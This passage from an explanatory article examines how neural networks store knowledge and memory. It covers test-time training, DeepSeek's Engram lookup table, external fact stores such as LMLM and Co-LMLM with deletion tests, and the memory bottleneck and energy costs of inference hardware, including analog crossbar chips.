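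These limits change when a transformer writes out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Their proof requires slightly modifying the rescaling between layers. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result, that a transformer can imitate a circuit by writing about as many steps as the circuit has gates.

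These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. They also assume that every step is correct. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and can't notice and correct its mistakes, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. The proofs also don't establish whether the text a model writes to help it compute an answer accurately describes how it reached that answer.

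### Weights that change during use

The cache grows with the text, and the model has to compare every new token with all of it. Alternatively, the model can store the text in a small set of weights that it rewrites as it reads. In 2021 Imanol Schlag and colleagues pointed out that attention without the exponential does this. The layer can then add the outer product vkᵀ for each token to one matrix and multiply that matrix by the query, so a linear associator runs inside the transformer. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the matrix has 16,384 entries however long the text is, whereas a cache exceeds that after 64 tokens.

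Storing entries in shared weights brings back interference between them. Schlag and colleagues reduced it by storing only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for that key. This amounts to a step of gradient descent, so it can still disturb older entries.

Test-time training extends the idea from a matrix to a small network that the model trains while it reads. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced layers of this kind in 2024 and tested them in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. These models kept improving their predictions as they read more text, while Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

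Titans, a design by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, adds rules for deciding what to keep. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and measures the error of its memory network M by the squared distance between M(k) and v. It then updates the memory's weights as follows:

S ← ηS − θ × (gradient of the error)

M ← (1 − α)M + S

An unexpected token produces a large gradient and therefore a large change. The term ηS carries some of that change to later tokens, and α makes old content fade. The model recomputes η, θ and α for each token, using weights that stay fixed during use.

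Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans could find details in texts of more than two million tokens and that it outperformed transformers of similar size, but their models had fewer than a billion parameters. Gavriel Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt the design in 2025 and found that it did not always beat established alternatives, although the memory network did improve on attention alone.

Larger experiments point to a trade-off between summarising a text and finding details in it. In late 2025, Arnuv Tandon, Sun and colleagues tested a newer form of test-time training on models with three billion parameters. The models' predictions improved with longer text as much as a full-attention transformer's did, and at 128,000 tokens they ran 2.7 times as fast. Full attention was still far better at retrieving a specific detail. Developers have responded by combining the two kinds of memory. In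 Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, three out of four layers use a matrix that the model rewrites as it reads, and the fourth uses ordinary attention.

In all these designs, the rewritten weights normally return to their starting values for the next text. They superimpose information, as other weights do, but hold it no longer than a cache would. Keeping the changes permanently would mean training on one conversation after another, and that kind of sequential training made the addition network forget its ones.

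### How much of the objection is left

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about expandable memory doesn't hold for transformers. The same matrices process ten tokens or 100,000, so the memory can grow without any change to the weights, at least up to the lengths developers have trained the model to handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that this supports them, since the designers succeeded by giving a network something like a tape. But the entries on this tape are overlapping vectors that the model finds by similarity, and no rule acts on them based on their form alone.

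Binding in a prompt also works, though less reliably than in a computer. Whether a model is systematic depends on whether the information is in its weights or in its prompt. The reversal curse affects facts that a model learned in training, such as the one about Daphne Barrington, but models could answer in both directions when the sentence was in the prompt. The fact behaves more like a structured record in the prompt than in the weights, where it resembles an entry in the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn ridiculed.

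Their demand that systematicity follow from the architecture is still unmet. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of tasks that required it to recombine made-up words. It then handled new combinations about as well as people did, but failed when the correct output was longer than any it had seen in training. Its systematicity came from the training tasks, and the same architecture trained differently might not have had it.

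It is also doubtful that language models merely implement a symbolic machine. The formal results show that a transformer that writes out its steps could implement one, but they are weak evidence of what trained models do. "The model looks up which country has Alice's label" describes many answers well, but it doesn't predict the errors with long lists, which depend on how similar the labels are. This is much closer to Smolensky's view that a symbolic account is useful but only approximately true than to Fodor and Pylyshyn's view.

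Their claim was about human minds, though, and a language model can refute only the general premise that no network could do such things. People might still think with classical symbols, and Gallistel and King have argued on separate grounds that brains need a memory they can read and write.

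## Can knowledge be moved out of the weights into a separate store?

The key-value cache lasts only as long as the software keeps a conversation, so it can't replace the weights as the store for facts learned in training. A lasting external store could, if the model can find the right entry in it. Those facts would then take up no room in the shared weights, and an engineer could delete one without disturbing the rest. Researchers have built such stores from plain text and from learned numbers, and have moved a good deal of factual knowledge into them, though so far mostly in small models.

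### Earlier designs

In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Neural Turing Machine, a network connected to a table of numbers that it could read and overwrite. At each step the network spread its attention over the rows, choosing them by content or position, and read or changed each row in proportion to the attention it received. These operations were smooth, so gradient descent could train the whole system, and it learned to copy and sort short lists. But the table held only temporary data for the current task, and what the network had learned about copying and sorting stayed in its weights.

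Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues named in 2020, keeps knowledge outside the network as text. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and puts them into the model's context. A simple version picks the four passages of Wikipedia that best match the words of the question. Engineers can update the collection at any time, and users can check the sources. However, the model has usually gone through ordinary training, so its weights contain their own version of many of the same facts, and deleting a document doesn't remove that version.

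Trained memory layers put a large table inside the network. Guillaume Lample and colleagues (2019) replaced some feed-forward layers with tables of learned keys and values, and used only the few best matches for each token. To search about a million keys, their method splits the query into halves and compares each half with a separate set of 1,024 half-keys. The half-keys combine into 1,048,576 full keys, so 2,048 comparisons are enough. Such a table adds storage with little extra computation, but gradient descent fills it with vectors that people cannot read as facts.

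### Looking up phrases by address

DeepSeek's Engram module, which Cheng and colleagues described in January 2026, doesn't search its table. It calculates row numbers from the last few tokens, much as an ordinary transformer uses a token's number to find its starting vector. The aim is to save layers such as the six that one model needed to identify Diana, Princess of Wales. At each position the module does the following:

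1. It treats tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
2. It takes the last two tokens as one phrase, g₂, and the last three as another, g₃.
3. For each phrase gₙ it calculates eight row numbers, zₙ,ₖ = φₙ,ₖ(gₙ), and reads the row eₙ,ₖ = Eₙ,ₖ[zₙ,ₖ] from each of eight tables.
4. It joins the sixteen rows end to end into one vector, e.

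The function φ is a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles the token numbers into a row number, so the same phrase always gets the same row. The reduced vocabulary allows almost 10 billion pairs of tokens and about a million billion triples, which is too many for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases share rows. In a table with a million rows, nearly 10,000 possible pairs would share each row, although most of those pairs never occur in real text. Using eight tables with different hash functions helps, because two phrases that share a row in one table almost certainly have different rows in the others.

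The retrieved vector is the same whatever the rest of the text says, so the module then checks it against the context:

k = W_K e and v = W_V e

α = σ(norm(h)·norm(k)/√d)

h ← h + αv

h is the model's current vector at this position, with d entries, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The result, α, acts as a gate. A score of 3 gives α = 0.95, which adds nearly all of v to the model's vector, while a score of −3 gives α = 0.05, which adds little of it. The gate can suppress a row that belongs to another phrase or to another meaning of the same phrase. The full module also mixes in results from a few earlier positions, but this made little difference in tests.

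In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". But the model has eight gates for every token, and the researchers displayed the gates that best matched this pattern. The table also covers only very short phrases. "Princess of Wales" may fit into three tokens, but "Diana, Princess of Wales" doesn't, so the rest of the model still has to connect the title with Diana.

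### Dividing the parameters

Some large models, known as mixtures of experts, select a few blocks of feed-forward weights, the experts, for each token. The unselected experts provide storage without adding computation, as do the unread rows of a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues asked how best to divide these spare parameters between experts and a table. They trained models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, using about a tenth of them for each token, and varied the share of spare parameters moved from experts to the table.

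In the best models, 20 to 25 per cent of the spare parameters were in the table. The improvement was consistent but small. In the larger models, the average error in predicting the next token fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109, so the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 1.4 per cent. With 60 per cent in the table, the models did about as well as those with no table, and beyond that they did worse. A table always returns the same rows for the same phrase, so it can't replace computation that depends on the context.

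Cheng and colleagues then compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, and the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters, which it consulted at layers 2 and 15 of its 30 layers. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Test | No table | With table | Gain in points |
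|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese poetry (CCPM) | 79.6 | 87.1 | 7.5 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| Facts about often obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

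The largest gain came on poetry, where fixed wording matters most. Scores on the two tests of plain factual recall improved least, as one would expect if the total number of parameters limits how many facts a model can hold. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the table freeing layers for the rest of the problem. The vectors at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. The table also seems to do some short-range work that attention would otherwise do. In a test of finding several separate items in a long text, the score rose from 84.2 to 97.0 per cent.

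They also switched the table off in the finished model. Its scores on factual tests dropped to between 29 and 44 per cent of their original level, whereas its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 per cent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model stores facts mainly in the table. But they caution that the model never ran without its table during training, so switching it off may disturb other abilities in unpredictable ways. They therefore interpret only these two extremes.

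The conclusion about facts needs the same caution. The test measures how much the model depends on the table, which may overstate how much the table contains. If the rows mainly help the model recognise a subject, removing them would stop it from retrieving facts about that subject that are still stored in its other weights.

### Training a model not to memorise

Neither RAG nor DeepSeek's module stops a model from learning facts in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to prevent this from the start of training. They now call their design a limited memory language model, or LMLM. One of their examples is the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". That Napoleon had a mother and a place of birth is general knowledge, useful in countless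 other sentences, and they want the weights to hold it. The date and the names are useful in very few, so they put those in a database:

1. GPT-4o marks the specific facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learns from these examples and marks the whole training text, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia.
2. Each fact becomes a database entry, such as Napoleon and "birth date" with the value "August 15th, 1769". The researchers collected 54.6 million entries.
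3. They insert a query and its result into the training text wherever a marked fact occurs. The model learns to write the query, but the training error leaves out the result.
4. In use, the model writes a query, a program finds the entry that matches it most closely, and the model continues with the value in its context.

The quantity that training reduces is the usual one with some terms missing:

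−(the sum of log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) over all tokens xₜ outside the retrieved values)

Gradient descent therefore never adjusts the weights to make "August 15th, 1769" more probable as the result of the query. When the date appears in the next sentence, the model can copy it from its context, so memorising it would help little. In a test on invented facts, the model quickly learned to predict the answers under ordinary training, but its error on the answers stayed high when these terms were left out.

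Zhao and colleagues measured factual precision by having models write short biographies and calculating the share of claims that a trusted source supported. A model with 382 million parameters scored 14.0 per cent after ordinary training on the same text and 31.9 per cent as an LMLM. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0 per cent. In T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, the LMLM's first five words included the correct answer in 58.1 per cent of cases, compared with 52.0 per cent for the ordinary model. On the stricter measure of whether the first token was right, the two were practically equal.

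### Queries without words

Many facts don't fit the pattern of subject, relation and value, and a query in words can miss the right entry because of its phrasing. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removes both limitations. When the model needs a fact, it produces only a marker. A program uses the model's vector at the marker as the query, finds the most similar vector in the store, and inserts the text stored with it. If no stored vector is similar enough, the model continues from its weights alone.

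The stored keys are the model's own vectors at the places where the facts occurred in the training text. Training has to make a query resemble the right key even when the surrounding words differ. To do this, Feldman and colleagues pair every marked fact with a question that it answers, and calculate a vector f at the fact's marker and a vector q at the end of the question. They then add a second quantity to the training error, whose main part for each fact is

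−log(exp(f·q/τ) / the sum of exp(f·q′/τ) over all questions q′ in the batch)

with τ = 0.07. This is the same conversion of scores into shares that attention uses. If f has a dot product of 0.8 with its own question and 0.3 with another, its own question gets more than 1,000 times the other's share. Training thus pulls each fact towards its question and pushes it away from all the others.

Feldman and colleagues tested models with 135 million and 360 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions that the larger models answered correctly after training on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. "Retrieval" means that four Wikipedia passages were placed before the question. The PopQA results cover only questions about rarely viewed subjects.

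| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary, with retrieval | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, with retrieval | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

Co-LMLM beats the ordinary model on all four tests, but ordinary retrieval beats Co-LMLM on two of them, common trivia and statement completion. Co-LMLM does better on rare subjects and on SimpleQA's deliberately difficult questions. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar split. Their LMLM wrote more accurate biographies than a model with retrieval, 23.9 per cent to 20.1, but lost on statement completion by 58.7 to 75.8. The comparison was not quite even, since the retrieval model's scores without retrieval are identical to those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had learned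 from different text. A whole passage gives a model several chances to find an answer, including answers that nobody marked as facts, but irrelevant passages can mislead a small model. Using both methods together gave the best score on every test.

According to Feldman and colleagues, Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score is in line with that of GPT-4o mini and higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is skewed in favour of the smaller model, because SimpleQA is meant to test knowledge stored in the weights and Co-LMLM looks up its answers. A fairer test of what the store can replace is a comparison with an openly available model that has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on far more text. That model scored higher than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA, at 45.1 per cent, but only 24.0 per cent on the rare subjects in PopQA. The store helps most with facts that appear too rarely in the training text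 for a model to memorise.

Moving facts out of the weights makes the network smaller, but the facts still need space. Feldman and colleagues' store for Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, each with a compressed key of 240 bytes. The keys alone take up about 58 gigabytes, compared with less than one gigabyte for the model. Such a store can use cheaper memory than the weights, because the program reads only a small part of it for each query.

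All these models are much smaller than the largest openly available ones, which have more than a trillion parameters. Larger models memorise many more facts in ordinary training, so they may gain less from a separate store. They may also make better use of retrieved passages, which could change the comparison with RAG.

### Deleting facts from the store

A database should be most useful when somebody wants a fact removed. Both LMLM papers tested this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The task is to make a model forget ten of these authors (5 per cent) so thoroughly that a statistical test can't distinguish its answers from those of a model that never learned about them. The model should still answer questions about the other invented authors, real writers and the world in general.

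Zhao et al. and Feldman et al. deleted the ten authors' entries without further training. Their models passed the statistical test, and their other abilities did not decline. By contrast, an ordinary model lost some of its knowledge about the remaining authors when a standard method was used to adjust its weights.

Deletion was easier in this test than it would often be in practice, because the researchers knew exactly which entries belonged to each author. Feldman and colleagues also built a store of 2.2 billion entries from web pages and Wikipedia. Removing a fact from that store would require finding every entry that contains it, and there may be hundreds with different wording.

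Deleting a fact from the store also doesn't remove it from the weights if the model has learned it there. With its store switched off, Co-LMLM still completed 33.3 per cent of the T-REx statements, about two thirds of the ordinary model's score. Zhao and colleagues' LMLM kept about three quarters. Some of these answers are probably guesses from general patterns, such as a person's nationality from their name. Others may come from facts that the marking missed or gave away. In a check of 25 documents, the program that marks facts for Co-LMLM missed 19 of 723 facts, and some of the questions written for training revealed a fact that came later in the text.

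### One shared adapter or a unit for each fact

In *Engram Injection* (October 2026), which is unrelated to DeepSeek's module, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues directly compared shared and separate storage. They left the weights of a three-billion-parameter model unchanged and stored new facts in small sets of additional weights. In one version, all facts shared a single set, called an adapter. In the other, each fact had its own removable unit, which the system selected by comparing the question with the unit's key.

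With a fixed amount of training, the shared adapter recalled all of 20 facts, 88 per cent of 60 and 39 per cent of 150. The separate units recalled every fact at both 60 and 150. This looks like the interference that distorted the memories in a linear associator, but each fact also got less training as the number of facts grew, and Siavoshian and colleagues say that their test can't separate the two causes. Lack of capacity is a less likely cause. The adapter has about 9.6 million parameters, which at Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits each would hold some 34 million bits, far more than 150 short facts need.

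The separate units take up about 220 kilobytes per fact, so 150 facts need about 32 megabytes, roughly the size of the shared adapter. But the bank grows with every fact while the adapter stays the same size, and 10,000 facts would need more than two gigabytes. The same 10,000 facts would take up about a megabyte as text.

Storing facts in separate units made them easy to delete. When the researchers removed the units for one group of TOFU facts, recall of that group fell from 98 to 1 per cent, while recall of the others stayed at 97 per cent. They point out that this doesn't prove that every trace of the deleted facts had gone.

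Their main experiment tested whether a system could keep track of facts that change, which a database does easily. If a user prefers Boston and later switches to Seattle, the system should answer "Boston" for a date before the change and "Seattle" for one after it. The researchers tested 62 such pairs of questions, seven days after the relevant fact, an interval they had left out of training. Two kinds of shared adapter got none of the pairs right. A program that discarded records from after the date in question and gave the model the four most relevant remaining ones got all 62 right. An AI assistant graded the answers without a human check, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

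### What people can read and edit

Moving knowledge into a separate store doesn't necessarily make it readable. Anyone with DeepSeek's software could calculate which rows the module uses for "Princess of Wales", but the rows contain only numbers, whose effect depends on the matrices and layers that process them. Hashing also makes different phrases share rows, so changing those rows would affect other phrases. *TF-Engram* (Ma and Jiang, 2026) describes such a shared row as an ambiguous mixture. It instead gives every phrase its own entry, filled with a vector from a separate text encoder rather than by training. This raised the average score of a model with 600 million parameters from 57.6 to 59.4 over ten tests. An engineer could delete one of these entries without changing the others, but still couldn't read it.

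Like frozen weights, the module's table doesn't change while the model is in use, so it can't record anything new from a conversation. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, take advantage of the fixed table by letting several servers read one copy. When they wrote, in March 2026, DeepSeek had not published the module's weights, so outsiders could not examine what training had stored in its rows.

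Documents for RAG and the entries of both LMLM designs are text, so an administrator can correct a date without knowing anything about the network. Co-LMLM also links every entry to its source document. But its queries are vectors, so she couldn't tell from a log what each one was meant to retrieve. Feldman and colleagues trained a variant that writes each query as a question in plain English. It scored 15.4 per cent on TriviaQA, compared with 36.9 per cent for the model with vector queries, and took about thirteen times as long to form a query.

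Readable entries can also be wrong. An AI model rated the marked items in the 25 documents, and the researchers checked part of its work. It classed 89 per cent of the items as real facts that were not duplicates, but only 76 per cent as having a correct span, question and answer. But someone who finds an error can trace it to one entry and correct it.

### What stays in the weights

To use a store, a network still has to understand the question, recognise that "born in" calls for a place, and fit the retrieved value into a sentence. None of the designs moves these language skills out of the weights. Leaving facts out of training didn't noticeably improve them, even though it might have left more room for them. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the ordinary model with 360 million parameters averaged 55.0 per cent and Co-LMLM 55.1. When both had learned only from Wikipedia,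 the ordinary model averaged 41.8 per cent and Co-LMLM 40.6.

There is also no clear line between facts and skills. Zhao and colleagues chose facts that fit into database entries, and they note that nobody has a systematic way to decide what else belongs outside the weights. A mathematician's knowledge of when to try a certain method doesn't break down into entries with a subject and a value. Even DeepSeek's table seems to have improved reasoning by freeing layers for it, rather than by storing reasoning in the table.

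Learning what to look up, and when, has proved harder than learning to use the result. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to PopQA questions, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of these, the search returned the wrong text. When asked who directed *The Photo*, for example, the model retrieved facts about a photographic magazine. In another 12, the model never searched for the fact it needed. When asked who wrote the screenplay for the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, genre and director, but not the screenwriter. In the remaining case, it retrieved the right fact but didn't use it.

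The researchers also forced the model to query the store before every answer. This raised its score on SimpleQA from 21.7 to 27.6 per cent and on TriviaQA from 36.9 to 43.3 per cent, so the store had contained many answers that the model didn't look for. But a fixed rule can't replace judging when to query. On the 1,399 PopQA questions, the rule corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

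## Why do neural networks run on computers that keep memory and processor apart?

Mathematically, a neural network computes directly with its stored weights, but the computer running it usually has to fetch every weight from a separate memory first. For a language model, this fetching can take far more time and energy than the arithmetic. Engineers know several ways to build memory that also calculates, but most models still run on computers with separate memory, partly because that memory is cheap and dense, and partly because weights stored as plain data are easy to copy.

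### The von Neumann bottleneck

In his 1977 Turing Award lecture, John Backus, who led the IBM team that created the programming language Fortran, described a computer as a processor, a memory and a tube between them that carries one word at a time. He called the tube the von Neumann bottleneck, because a program can change the large contents of the memory only by moving single words back and forth through it. Much of this traffic, he added, consists of addresses rather than useful data.

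Backus wanted new programming languages and new machines. *Function-level computing* (Backus, 1982) describes a computer that Gyula Mago was designing at the University of North Carolina, with up to a million small cells arranged in a tree. The cells at the bottom would both store and process data, while simpler cells above them would carry results. To divide every number in a list by the sum of their squares, the bottom cells would all square their numbers at once. The tree would add up the squares and send the total back down for the bottom cells to do the division.

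The computer scientist John McCarthy replied in *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978) that parallelism solves the bottleneck, whichever style the programmer uses. Graphics processors have partly proved him right, since they do thousands of multiplications at once. But a thousand multipliers need a thousand times as many numbers as one, so parallelism helps only if the connection to memory gets wider too, or if the processor uses each number several times after fetching it.

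### One token from eight billion weights

Take a language model with eight billion weights of two bytes each. To produce one token for one user, the processor has to read all 16 gigabytes. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 16 billion operations. NVIDIA's specification for its Rubin graphics processor lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second and 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At those speeds the two jobs take

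reading: (16 × 10⁹) / (19.2 × 10¹²) seconds = 0.83 milliseconds

arithmetic: (16 × 10⁹) / (4 × 10¹⁵) seconds = 0.004 milliseconds

The processor can calculate while the weights arrive, but its multipliers would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so doubling the speed of the arithmetic would make almost no difference. Both figures are peak values that real software doesn't quite reach. A preliminary NVIDIA data sheet from June 2026 gave a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, which would cut the reading time to 0.73 milliseconds.

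Reading a prompt is different because the model has all the tokens from the start and can process them together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 4 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the processor reads the weights only once. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that arithmetic therefore often limits how fast a model reads the prompt, while memory limits how fast it generates new tokens. For Alibaba's Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) puts the number of bytes per operation about 100 times higher when generating tokens than when reading the prompt.

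Companies that serve many users get a similar benefit by batching, which means generating the next token for several users in one pass through the weights. Each matrix arrives once, and the processor multiplies it by every user's vector before going on to the next. For the same model and processor, the times for one pass are:

| Users in the batch | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Weights read per token produced |
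|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 ms | 0.004 ms | 16 GB |
| 32 | 0.83 ms | 0.13 ms | 500 MB |
| 208 | 0.83 ms | 0.83 ms | 77 MB |
| 1,000 | 0.83 ms | 4.0 ms | 16 MB |

Up to about 200 users, each additional user adds almost nothing to the time spent on the weights. But the users can't share their key-value caches. Llama 3.1 8B needs 131 kilobytes of cache per token, so 200 users with 10,000 tokens each need 262 gigabytes in total. The processor also has to read these caches before each user gets the next token, which takes almost 14 milliseconds. Batching also does little for someone running a model alone on a laptop.

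The gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth has grown. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of NVIDIA's processors on 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models that write out their reasoning add to the load on memory. For a single user of the model above, the processor must read 16 terabytes of weights to produce 1,000 tokens of intermediate steps.

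### The energy of fetching a number

Moving a number takes energy because the computer has to charge and discharge the wire that carries it, and a longer wire needs more charge. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists the energy of memory accesses that deliver 64 bits at a time, enough for four 16-bit weights. Dividing by four gives the cost of one weight, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

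| Operation on one 16-bit number | Energy | Compared with multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.21 pJ | 1 |
| Fetch from a small memory on the chip | 1.9 pJ | 9 |
| Fetch from HBM2, a stacked memory beside the processor | 88 pJ | 420 |
| Fetch from ordinary DDR3 or DDR4 memory | 325 pJ | 1,500 |

For one token from the eight-billion-weight model, fetching the data from HBM2 takes about 0.7 joules, while the multiplications and additions take less than 0.003. HBM2 is several generations old, so the current ratio will differ, but better manufacturing has helped arithmetic more than memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares chips with features of 45 and 7 nanometres. The energy of a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.3 picojoules, while that of a 64-bit access to DDR memory stayed at about 1,300. Lee works for SK Hynix, a memory manufacturer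 with an interest in the subject, but the measurements come from earlier work at Stanford and Google.

Batching also divides the energy among users. With 200 users, each user's share of the 0.7 joules is 0.0035 joules, about as much as the arithmetic uses. In practice, memory often still uses most of the energy. *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) simulated generating text for 8 to 128 users at once, and external memory used 61 to 94 per cent of the energy. The simulated chip had less than a megabyte of on-chip memory, so a chip with more might spend a smaller share on external memory.

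Designers of conventional chips also save energy by using fewer bits for each weight and by reusing numbers once they reach the chip. With 4-bit weights, the model above takes up 4 gigabytes instead of 16, and *Any-Rate* (2026) treats the energy of generating text for one user as proportional to the bits read. To reuse numbers, Google's tensor processing units have a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass them directly to their neighbours. According to Jouppi's *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), this grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of a calculation more than tenfold.

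### Putting the memory on the chip

If a model fits into memory on the processor chip, its weights don't have to travel over long wires from a separate memory chip. IBM's NorthPole, which Dharmendra Modha and colleagues described in 2023, has 256 cores, each with memory next to its arithmetic circuits, and 224 megabytes of memory in total. It reads no weights from outside while it runs. On ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising images, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with similar 12-nanometre technology, and its response time was 22 times shorter.

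The IBM team then ran a language model with three billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards in 2024. The system took less than a millisecond per token for each user and produced 28,356 tokens per second in total, using 672 watts. It was 73 times as energy-efficient as the graphics processor with the quickest response. That comparison favors NorthPole, because a graphics processor set up for quick responses serves few users at a time and so benefits little from batching.

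Keeping all the weights in fast on-chip memory is difficult because it takes up much more area per bit than the memory in separate chips. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) reports that each chip of the Groq 3, a recent design of this type, has half a gigabyte of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of about 150 terabytes per second. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 2,000 of these chips but would fit in the memory of four Rubin processors. Ma and Patterson report that Groq and its competitor Cerebras both started with on-chip memory alone and later had to add external memory. In 2026 several companies began to combine the two kinds of chip, using one to process the prompt and the other to generate the answer.

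Another option is to put small processors into the memory chips. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, are sceptical of this for large language models. Each processor in such a chip works on a bank of perhaps 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers have to cut the model into pieces that rarely exchange data. Even a single feed-forward matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, at 117 megabytes, is too big for one bank. Logic circuits are also slower when they are made with the manufacturing process for memory, and they take up space that could store data. Ma and Patterson would rather put separate memory and processor chips very close together, though they think processors inside memory may suit phones, which run smaller models for one person.

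The company UPMEM estimated that its commercial memory chips with built-in processors cut the energy of an operation from 3,010 to 170 picojoules. But Lee and Bruck cite a later evaluation in which the same hardware used 11 to 20 per cent less energy on some database operations and 58 per cent more on others.

### Multiplying with currents

All the designs described so far use digital circuits to multiply. In an analog in-memory chip, the memory cell itself does the multiplication. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) uses this difference to distinguish analog chips from digital in-memory chips, which add logic gates to the cells.

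The best-known analog design is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell has a conductance G, which measures how easily current flows through it, and this conductance is the weight. The inputs are voltages on the horizontal wires. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage:

I = G × V

By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into each vertical wire add up, so the total at the bottom is G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …, which is the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network computes.

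The first worked example in the account of units and weights had inputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 and weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3. On the chip, 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, and a conductance of 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1. Conductances can't be negative, so the chip uses a positive and a negative column and subtracts the negative column's current from the positive column's. The cells in the positive column have conductances of 8 and 3 microsiemens and carry 0.8 and 0.6 microamperes. The cell in the negative column has a conductance of 4 microsiemens and carries 0.2 microamperes. The difference is 1.2 microamperes, which represents 1.2, and adding the bias of −0.1 gives 1.1, as before.

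A grid with 256 inputs and 256 outputs does 65,536 such multiplications at once, and no weight moves. The price is precision:

- Noise. Engineers can't set a conductance exactly, and it fluctuates when the chip reads it. If the cell meant to have 8 microsiemens has 8.4, the result above becomes 1.14 instead of 1.1. Independent errors of similar size in 256 cells add up to about sixteen times the error of one.
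- Drift. In phase-change memory, a short pulse of heat sets how much of the material in a cell is crystalline and how much is glassy. The glassy part then slowly conducts less and less, roughly as G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν. With ν = 0.05, a cell loses about 30 per cent of its one-minute conductance within a day. A chip could correct for this by scaling its outputs if every cell drifted equally, but ν varies from cell to cell.
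- Conversion. The rest of the system is usually digital, so the chip has to turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels that a converter must distinguish. One conversion serves a whole column of cells, so large grids waste less on it than small ones.

Training is even harder on chips that store weights as conductances. Gradient descent makes many tiny changes to every weight, but an electrical pulse often changes a conductance by an unpredictable amount, and the conductance of a phase-change cell can rise gradually but falls only abruptly. Rewriting also wears out the cells. Developers therefore usually train the network on conventional computers, often adding noise so that it learns to tolerate errors, and then write the finished weights into the chip.

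Transformers pose a further problem because the keys and values in attention change with every token. Memory cells that are slow to write and wear out are poorly suited to storing them, so an analog chip for language models still needs conventional memory and arithmetic for attention.

### Results from phase-change chips

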